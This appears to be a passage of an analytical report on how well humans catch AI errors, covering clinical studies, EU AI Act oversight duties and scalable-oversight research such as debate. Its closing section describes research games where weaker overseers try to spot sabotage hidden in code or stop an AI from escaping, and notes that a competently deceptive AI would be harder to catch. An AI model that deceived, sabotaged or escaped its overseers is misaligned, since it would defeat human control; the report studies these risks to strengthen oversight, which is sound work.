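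However, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some radiologists opened the AI software mainly for mammograms it had tagged as normal and used other software for the rest. If they also switched when a tagged mammogram looked suspicious, some cancers would have moved into the group read without AI. Radiologists using the AI also sent slightly more of the women with normal tags for further tests (12.3 versus 10.8 per 1,000), which does not fit well with careless reading. And with only 45 cancers, the true ratio of the two detection rates could be from about 0.3 to 1.

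Reviewing the mammograms tagged as normal also led to 1,905 recalls for further tests in the AI group, about 95 for each cancer found, compared with about seven for each cancer in the group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these mammograms. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the other group, and it would have recalled 15% fewer women instead of 2.5% fewer. Here, human review of the outputs the AI was most confident about added little, as the arithmetic of review predicts for a very accurate system.

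### Colonoscopy in ordinary practice

The US Veterans Health Administration tested AI for colonoscopy on a similar scale. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 randomly selected facilities that received the devices and 97 that did not. The share of examinations in which endoscopists found adenomas rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after the devices arrived, while at the other facilities it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. A much smaller randomized trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found no significant difference (34.5% with AI, 32.9% without), but with 914 patients it could have missed a gain as large as the one at the Veterans facilities.

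The Veterans study is somewhat reassuring about commission errors. Half of the 124 endoscopists surveyed said the AI raised too many false alarms, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Yet endoscopists with the devices did not take significantly more samples of harmless tissue than those without them. So they seem to have dismissed most of the false alarms, perhaps because endoscopists can usually tell a fold of bowel from a polyp.

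It is harder to tell how the endoscopists handled the AI's omissions. An endoscopist who finds every adenoma the AI marks but overlooks more of the unmarked ones could still have a higher detection rate than before. The AI made no significant difference to the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous growth. This is mildly reassuring, because if the AI is worse at marking these lesions, endoscopists who had come to wait for its marks should have found fewer of them.

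The study has no record of which examinations used the AI and does not settle whether the endoscopists lost any unaided skill. An editorial described in Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that the device could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

### Doctors who read a chatbot's assessment

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist as usual or to talk to a chatbot first, with or without help from staff. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with suggested diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after patients used the chatbot alone, compared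 with 4.4 minutes without it.

To check whether doctors had adopted the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a program to distinguish notes written after the chatbot's reports from notes written without them. The program did about as well as chance, which Tao and colleagues call compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

The result is encouraging, but the trial made copying difficult. Tao and colleagues had doctors view the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes. Many hospitals would put such a report directly into the patient's record. A doctor could also accept the chatbot's diagnosis and write it up in the usual way, and the program might then find nothing unusual. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the suggested diagnoses as one of the chatbot's most valuable features, so the suggestions presumably influenced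 some decisions.

The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases. In most of the other cases the doctor had written no diagnosis, and outright disagreement was rare. Without an independent record of which diagnoses were right, we can't tell whether they agreed because both were right or because the doctors had accepted the chatbot's mistakes.

The trial also shows that doctors can use the time saved to see more patients, which helps those who are waiting but leaves no extra time for checking the AI. Participating doctors saw an average of 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial. They spent about 15 seconds reading each of the chatbot's reports.

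Together, the field studies make it unlikely that well-designed clinical AI is doing widespread harm because of poor review. They don't show that clinicians catch more errors in practice than in experiments, because they hardly measure how often clinicians catch errors, apart from false alarms in colonoscopy.

### From experts to less expert reviewers

The second inference starts from the idea that if trained experts miss many of an AI's errors, people with less training will miss more. This is plausible under the formula c ≈ h × s, because reviewers with less expertise are less likely to know the right answer, which lowers h, and may also give up right answers more readily, which lowers s. In all three experiments that compared clinicians by experience, the least experienced caught the fewest errors.

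The argument is sound when the task and the AI stay the same. If a hospital had technicians rather than radiologists review mammograms, it should expect more of the AI's errors to get through. The argument is weaker when the task changes, because h depends on how hard an error is to spot as well as on who is looking for it, so an untrained person can do better at an easy check than a specialist does at a hard one.

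In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. With the original table on the screen, they caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table. Even the most experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues caught only 45.5% of the AI's errors.

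The workers did much worse when checking the AI's work required knowledge. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but 79% of workers rejected it; seeing why it was correct required a good understanding of those rules. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore miss a large share of the AI's errors and also reject a large share of its correct answers. No group in the experiment worked without AI, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors the workers would have recognized on their own.

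Some of their other behavior resembled that of clinicians. Workers who began with three wrong figures treated the next seven about the same as workers who began with three right ones, much as physicians in the heart-sound experiment were slow to react to a failing AI. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, although it was worth only £0.75. The extra work of supplying a correct figure made workers less likely to correct the AI's errors but also less likely to reject its right figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer.

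Attitudes to AI predicted how well these workers caught its errors, but not how doctors behaved in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues. Choosing reviewers by their opinions of AI would therefore be risky.

### Decisions without a clear right answer

Many reviewers outside medicine judge people, and their mistakes are harder to identify than a missed tumor. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

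The professionals went against nearly half of the advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but their rejections did not target the discriminatory system. If reviewers reject wrong and right outputs equally often, c equals w, and review improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than half the time. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

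The professionals may have had little chance of detecting the bias. A single decision to turn down a qualified woman can look reasonable, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions about men and women. Abulibdeh and colleagues make the same point about patients. In both fields, even experts are poorly placed to find this kind of error when they review one case at a time.

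### Other differences between reviewers

Clinicians sometimes learn from a biopsy or a later scan that they were wrong. A manager who rejects a job applicant almost never learns how that person would have done, and a bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the borrower would have repaid it. With so little feedback, reviewers have less chance to improve their judgment and more trouble noticing when an AI gets worse. Some other fields have better feedback than medicine. For example, a programmer who reviews AI-written code can often run a test and see within seconds whether it works.

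Reviewers employed only to check an AI may still miss many of its errors, even though they have no patients to treat. Screening radiologists are in roughly that position. They spend much of their time reading images of women they will never treat, and they still missed 30% of the cancers that Evans and colleagues added to a clinic's normal work. So the distractions of patient care cannot explain all of the clinical failures. A dedicated checker also sees long runs of cases with nothing wrong, which is when people miss the most, and may know less about each case than a doctor who has examined the patient.

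Reviewers' authority also varies by job. A commentary summarized by Duke Health lists four things a reviewer needs, including time, knowledge of the system and the authority to overrule it. Clinicians often lack the time and knowledge, but they usually have the authority. An online worker or a junior employee may have more time but much less authority. Even if such a reviewer caught most errors in an experiment, they might prevent few at work, because someone else could ignore their objections.

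A reviewer's chance of catching an error also depends on how the error arises. Medical AI often fails on images that are hard for people too, which lowers h. When a language model invents a court case, by contrast, a reviewer can look it up without being better at law than the model. When somebody is trying to deceive the AI, as in fraud or attempts to post banned material, a disguise that fools the AI may also fool the reviewer. Nobody designed the mammograms in these experiments to mislead radiologists, so clinical catch rates may overstate how often reviewers would catch deliberate deception.

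Clinical findings that depend on statistics or on general features of human judgment carry over better than those tied to a particular task or way of organizing the work.

| Clinical finding | How well it transfers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice leads some people to give up right answers | Well | Students, pilots and online workers also follow wrong advice |
| One reviewer seldom notices that an AI has become less accurate | Well | The number of checked cases needed is the same in any field, and feedback is often scarcer than in medicine |
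| Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare | Partly | The evidence is strong for visual search but thin for other kinds of checking |
| More experienced reviewers catch more errors | Partly | This holds within a task, but novices can do well where errors are easy to check |
| Using AI erodes unaided skill | Partly | Results conflict even within colonoscopy, and some reviewers never did the task themselves |
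| A specific catch rate, such as 45.5% on mammograms | Poorly | It depends on the task, the AI and the kind of error |
| Good average results from AI-supported screening | Poorly | They depend on how good the AI is and on safeguards such as second readers and follow-up tests |

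## What the evidence means for the EU AI Act and other legal duties of human oversight

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which include most diagnostic AI as well as systems that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The duty falls on both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a company that sells mammography AI is a provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer.

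### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify some for the deployer to carry out, or both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

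Providers must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| The overseer must be able to | What the clinical evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | One clinician usually sees too few checked cases to notice a decline |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed its errors |
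| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations help when they are easier to check than the case itself, which medical explanations seldom are |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Clinicians who had this power caught anywhere from about 20% to 90% of the AI's errors |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | This helps only after someone has noticed a failure |

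Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. A provider could design a system that sends doctors only the cases where its confidence is low, or one that asks for the doctor's answer before showing its own. The article therefore allows the remedies with the best evidence, but it doesn't require any of them.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Since either person can block a match, two people stop more false matches than one would, but they also reject more true ones. That is reasonable if a false match does much more harm than a missed one.

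The second person adds less if both people mistake the same lookalikes for a match, just as two radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for a second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. So the second check may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

### Awareness of the bias and the power to override

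A provider could probably meet the requirement on automation bias without improving anyone's decisions. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a warning in the manual or a short training video might be enough. Awareness is also a poor predictor of behavior. For example, the residents who read breast reports often followed the AI's wrong estimates even though they had less confidence in them.

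*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. The drafting history does not explain why automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. The analysis also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context is a particular problem because a company that sells an AI tool can't control how many patients a hospital books per hour.

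Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, which Cabitza and colleagues consider more common in medicine. Providers of very accurate systems should therefore be careful with general warnings about over-reliance, because even a small rise in how often clinicians override correct outputs could cancel out any benefit from catching more errors.

The Act may offer a better basis for making providers deal with automation bias, because it requires oversight to address the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of proper use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behavior. If a provider sells a tool as a second opinion for doctors who have already assessed the patient, a doctor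 who simply accepts the tool's answers is misusing it. After three decades of research on automation bias, the provider could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable. Courts may not accept this reading. If they did, a provider would have to plan for doctors who defer to the tool, and telling them not to might not be enough.

The power to override an AI also does not ensure that clinicians will catch its errors. The least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment and the senior residents who read written reports were equally free to reject the AI's advice, but their rates of catching its errors were at opposite ends of the range. An inspector could not tell which group was protecting patients by confirming that the override button worked.

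### What hospitals and other deployers must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check the output, though the article doesn't mention time. Deployers may otherwise organize their own staff and resources as they see fit when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

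"Competence" is also open to interpretation. A radiologist with the right qualifications is competent in the ordinary sense, but qualifications don't measure how often that radiologist would catch a particular AI's errors, and they remain valid even if the radiologist's unaided skill declines. If deskilling occurs, a hospital that checks competence only at hiring could gradually fall out of compliance without knowing it.

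Deployers must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions. If a hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The monitoring duty fits the evidence better than Article 14's reliance on individual overseers to detect anomalies, because a hospital can pool cases from all its clinicians. But a hospital that rarely checks the AI's outputs against the right answers will rarely find a reason to stop using the system.

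The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be enough for a tool whose errors come to light within days, but cancers missed at screening can take years to appear. If a hospital deleted its mammography logs after six months, it would lose the record of the AI's advice long before it learned which advice was wrong.

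A separate duty concerns AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly, and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted in July 2026, requires them only to take measures that help staff develop it. The regulation also states that organizations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers made the change partly to reduce the burden on smaller companies.

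This change may make little difference to how often physicians catch AI errors, since such errors misled physicians even after a 20-hour course. It could matter more when doctors use a general-purpose chatbot that is not sold as a medical device. The high-risk rules will often not cover such a chatbot, and the literacy duty is then one of the few that the Act places on the hospital.

### Whether anyone has to test the overseers

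Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch the system's errors (c) or spoil its correct outputs (w). Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Their technical documentation must also assess which oversight measures the system needs, but a provider could write that assessment without running any experiments on users. A regulator can therefore expect to see the AI's error rate, e, but not c or w, which it would need to calculate the error rate of the AI and the reviewer together.

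The gap has a practical cause. The provider can run tests before it sells the system, but how often people catch the system's errors depends partly on the deployer's staff and workload. The deployer could test its own staff, but Article 26 does not require it to.

The European Commission's guidance so far has focused on which systems count as high-risk. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, is meant to help organizations make that decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts clarify that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a doctor will check every output.

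Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines are coming to help organizations comply with the rules. The amended Act requires the Commission's guidelines to cover both Article 14 and Article 26. Technical standards, which give providers a detailed way to show that they comply, are delayed.

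The guidelines or standards could include a two-stage test. Before selling a system, the provider would show a sample of its intended users a mixture of right and wrong outputs, then publish how often they caught the wrong ones and how often they spoiled the right ones. The hospital would then repeat a smaller version with its own staff, using planted errors. A single pass mark for every system would not be useful, because an acceptable catch rate depends on how often the AI errs, how often reviewers spoil its correct outputs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

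### When the rules apply

Regulation 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in regulated products. The reasons included late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The AI literacy duty began to apply (weaker since July 27, 2026) |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will relax for AI in certain regulated products |
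| December 2, 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending |
| August 2, 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Many systems already in use will be exempt for longer. If a provider has put even one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities. But an AI system can get worse even if its design stays the same, as when a hospital buys new scanners or its patients change, so some of the systems most in need of monitoring could remain exempt.

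### How the Act treats medical AI

Medical AI is generally high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the device before it goes on sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the thyroid tool, mammography AI and polyp detectors should all count as high-risk. The Act also lists some health uses as high-risk, including emergency triage, and the earlier date of December 2027 applies to those.

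This could change before the rules apply to medical devices. For products in Section A of the Act's first annex, which currently include medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product's own rules. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and EU lawmakers write similar requirements into the product rules instead. The Commission has proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law, which it published on December 16, 2025 (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*).

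The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text. After the committee's decision, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies that have a commercial interest in independent testing, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

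The July regulation has already moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must write the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into the machinery rules in time for August 2028, but the list of provisions it has to carry over does not include Article 26. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices, manufacturers would still have to design for oversight, but the AI Act would no longer oblige hospitals to assign competent overseers. Yet hospitals control the staffing, workload and training that partly determine the catch rate.

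Even if medical devices stay in Section A, the Commission can relax some duties, including Article 14 but not Article 26, where device law gives equivalent protection. Relaxing Article 14 would not necessarily weaken human review, because device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, taking into account users' training and working conditions. Manufacturers commonly test their products with users for this purpose. If those tests included wrong AI outputs, they would reveal more about oversight than a warning about automation bias.

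### Green's argument against oversight duties

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies end up legitimizing flawed algorithms. He says an agency can adopt an otherwise unacceptable system by promising that a person will oversee it, and that the agency and the vendor can then blame that person when the system does harm.

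Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The clinical evidence only partly supports Green's first point. Some clinicians catch most of an AI's errors, but a legislator can't assume they will. The point is stronger for the kinds of decisions Green had in mind. In tests by the Commission's own researchers, hiring and lending professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one.

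The criticism that human oversight legitimizes flawed systems applies better to some laws than to others. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organization has an incentive to add a person to avoid the restriction. An organization can't avoid the AI Act's requirements this way if human involvement has no effect on how a system is classified. The Act also treats oversight as a way to deal particularly with risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements.

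Those other requirements are the main reply to Green. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and keep monitoring their systems after sale. These duties can protect patients even when reviewers perform badly. If a provider cuts an AI's error rate from 10% to 5%, it prevents as many errors as a reviewer who catches half of the original errors and never changes a correct output to a wrong one.

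However, the duties partly depend on one another. A provider might accept a higher error rate, or judge a remaining risk tolerable, because it expects doctors to catch the mistakes. If doctors catch only a fifth of them, the risk assessment is wrong too. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable whenever a provider relies on the reviewer to make a system safe enough. A public vote on every hospital tool would be excessive, but a hospital could publish the results of a local test.

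Human review also has purposes that a catch rate doesn't measure. People affected by a decision may want someone who can explain it, listen to an objection and take responsibility for the result. Review after a complaint may even be more accurate than routine review, because contested cases are more likely to contain errors and complaints can bring new information. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of all its decisions but in 30% of those that people contest. To reduce errors overall, a routine reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to make a correct decision wrong. For a reviewer of contested decisions, the ratio only has to exceed about 2.3.

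Complaints can't replace other safeguards in medicine, because a patient whose cancer the AI and the doctor both missed has no reason to complain until much later. Patients may not know that an AI was involved. The Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a stand-alone high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but this requirement doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

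The Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee who does the overseeing. This answers part of Green's objection about blame, but who pays when a patient sues still depends largely on other laws. Critics such as Abulibdeh and colleagues fear that clinicians will bear too much of the responsibility.

### Rules in the United States, Britain and medicines manufacture

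In the United States, a 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from medical-device regulation if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyze medical images, and it must let health professionals review the basis of its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Green's objection is much stronger here than against the AI Act, because doctors' ability to review the recommendations is part of the reason the regulator doesn't examine the product. The exemption doesn't require that doctors actually review the software's reasoning or catch its mistakes.

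The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version warned that a single recommendation could encourage automation bias more than a list of options. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the earlier preference for lists, because radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave one.

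Before issuing its recommendations in September 2026, Britain's National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare asked for evidence on how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organizations and individuals. This division affects oversight because an organization that is held responsible for missed errors has more reason to find out how many its reviewers miss.

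The EU's draft rules on AI in medicines manufacture, known as Annex 22, come closer to requiring a test of the reviewer. The Commission published the draft for consultation in July 2025. It would keep generative AI, including large language models, out of manufacturing tasks that directly affect patient safety or product quality. If a manufacturer tests a permitted model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process.

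EU rules for sterile medicines require people who inspect containers by eye to requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects, in conditions that account for fatigue and the speed of the production line. A hospital could similarly test its radiologists on planted AI errors, although it would first have to find enough cases where the right answer is certain.

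## What the evidence means for people checking AI more capable than themselves

A radiologist who reviews an AI's reading of a mammogram could have read the mammogram without it. People who check the most capable AI systems often judge work they could not have done themselves, such as a long mathematical argument or thousands of lines of code. Their judgments also shape the systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce more of the kinds of answers that human raters preferred.

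Using reviewers' corrections to improve an AI tends to lower h, the reviewers' unaided accuracy on the AI's errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and its reviewers would recognize 60 of them, so h is 60%. If developers use the reviewers' corrections to remove 50 of those 60 and none of the others, the AI makes half as many errors. But the reviewers would recognize only 10 of the remaining 50, so h falls to 20%. AI systems already outperform physicians on some difficult diagnoses, so part of this problem already exists in medicine.

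Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Most of these methods use AI to help.

### Non-experts with an AI assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test such methods without waiting for superhuman AI. Researchers pick a task on which an AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against the experts'.

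Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people chatted with an AI assistant however they liked. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it.

| Share of answers right | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
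| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone, which is unusual. But the figures for people come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had done too well alone to count as a non-expert. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do if the AI knew more than everyone else.

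Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the exam results, which is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Participants who got a question right had sent the AI fewer messages about it than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and a second dataset showed the same pattern.

That strategy could produce the whole gain. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 57% right. If that person asks the AI instead of guessing, and the AI is right 57% of the time, as it was when asked directly, the score rises to 76%. This assumes that the AI does equally well on the questions the person doesn't know, which is probably generous. The message counts are also weak evidence by themselves, because people may ask more about harder questions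 and because the story questions showed no such pattern. Still, a person can use this strategy without finding a mistake in the AI's reasoning, and it stops helping once the AI knows everything its users know.

### When reviewers know almost nothing about the subject

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, then chatted with an OpenAI language model and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

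Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% of the time after the conversation. They would have done better by accepting the model's direct answers, which were right 75% of the time. When the model's direct answer was wrong, people still ended up right in 72 of 192 cases, a catch rate (c) of about 38%. Their overall score implies that when the model was right, they were wrong in about 18% of cases (w). The ratio c/w is about 2.1, but it has to exceed 3 for review to help when an AI is right 75% of the time.

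Even the 38% figure overstates how well people catch a model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the person had no error to catch. In 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. An AI with consistent but mistaken beliefs, or one that deceived people competently, would give them fewer contradictions to find.

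Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments the AI had written for both answers. When the model's direct answer was wrong, those who read them were right more often than the other half, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and the arguments did not reliably increase how much people improved on their first answers. Everyone had committed to an answer before consulting the AI, as in cognitive forcing, but those answers were little better than guesses, so people had little reason to defend them.

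In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave reviewers much more time and better tools. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers recorded a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, but experts thought only about 40% of these were likely to help. Freelancers with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

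Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. If GPT-4 describes a legal rule correctly and then misapplies it, someone who looks up the rule will find the description accurate and may trust the conclusion more.

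Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI output and were right 73% of the time. The best two outscored all 106 people in the main study, while two others did worse than nearly all of them. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results can't show that AI made people in the main study less accurate. But they raise the possibility that seeing the AI's answer first hurt some good researchers more than it helped them.

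### Letting two AI systems argue

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. In the strictest version, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step that the judge can check.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes how far debate could, in theory, extend what a judge can check. A judge who can solve only problems that take a manageable number of steps (the class P) could certify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). PSPACE is thought to contain problems far beyond the judge's own ability. The guarantee assumes that the debaters argue as well as possible and that the judge gets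 the final step right, so it fails if the judge believes a persuasive falsehood at that step.

People have done well at judging AI arguments in some experiments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from a single AI adviser, and 60% with no help. The researchers had assigned the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

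Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when advisers become more persuasive. They had AI models write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. As single advisers became more persuasive, an AI judge agreed with them more often and got fewer answers right, because picking the most persuasive version helped advisers more when they were wrong. In debates, the same method made the judge more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more.

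Debate probably has a smaller advantage over an ordinary AI assistant than these figures suggest, because most assistants are not wrong half the time. The judges' disadvantage was also artificial, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out is true of most of the positive findings. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could give them verified quotations from it. More quotations won't necessarily help a person who can't follow an AI's reasoning.

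In a newer experiment that withheld no text from its judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. People then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

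The rise in accuracy to 57.6% is statistically significant, but accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who ignored the debate and guessed the second time would also have improved on average. The 57.6% figure comes from about 90 people, too few to distinguish it reliably from chance. The most accurate method combined several people's votes after the debate, giving more weight to confident votes, and reached 65.3%. These results support debate as an aid to human judges, but many errors still went uncaught.

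### How oversight changes as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how a weaker overseer's chances depend on how far ahead the other system is. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

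p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower in the game would therefore win one time in 11. But general ability helps more in some games than in others, so Engels and colleagues also estimated how ratings in each game rise with a model's general rating. The table gives their estimates for an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
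|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the least impressive, because a judge who flips a coin would be right half the time.

The estimates account for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of three checks succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds of success in each game, and those odds still fell as the overall gap widened.

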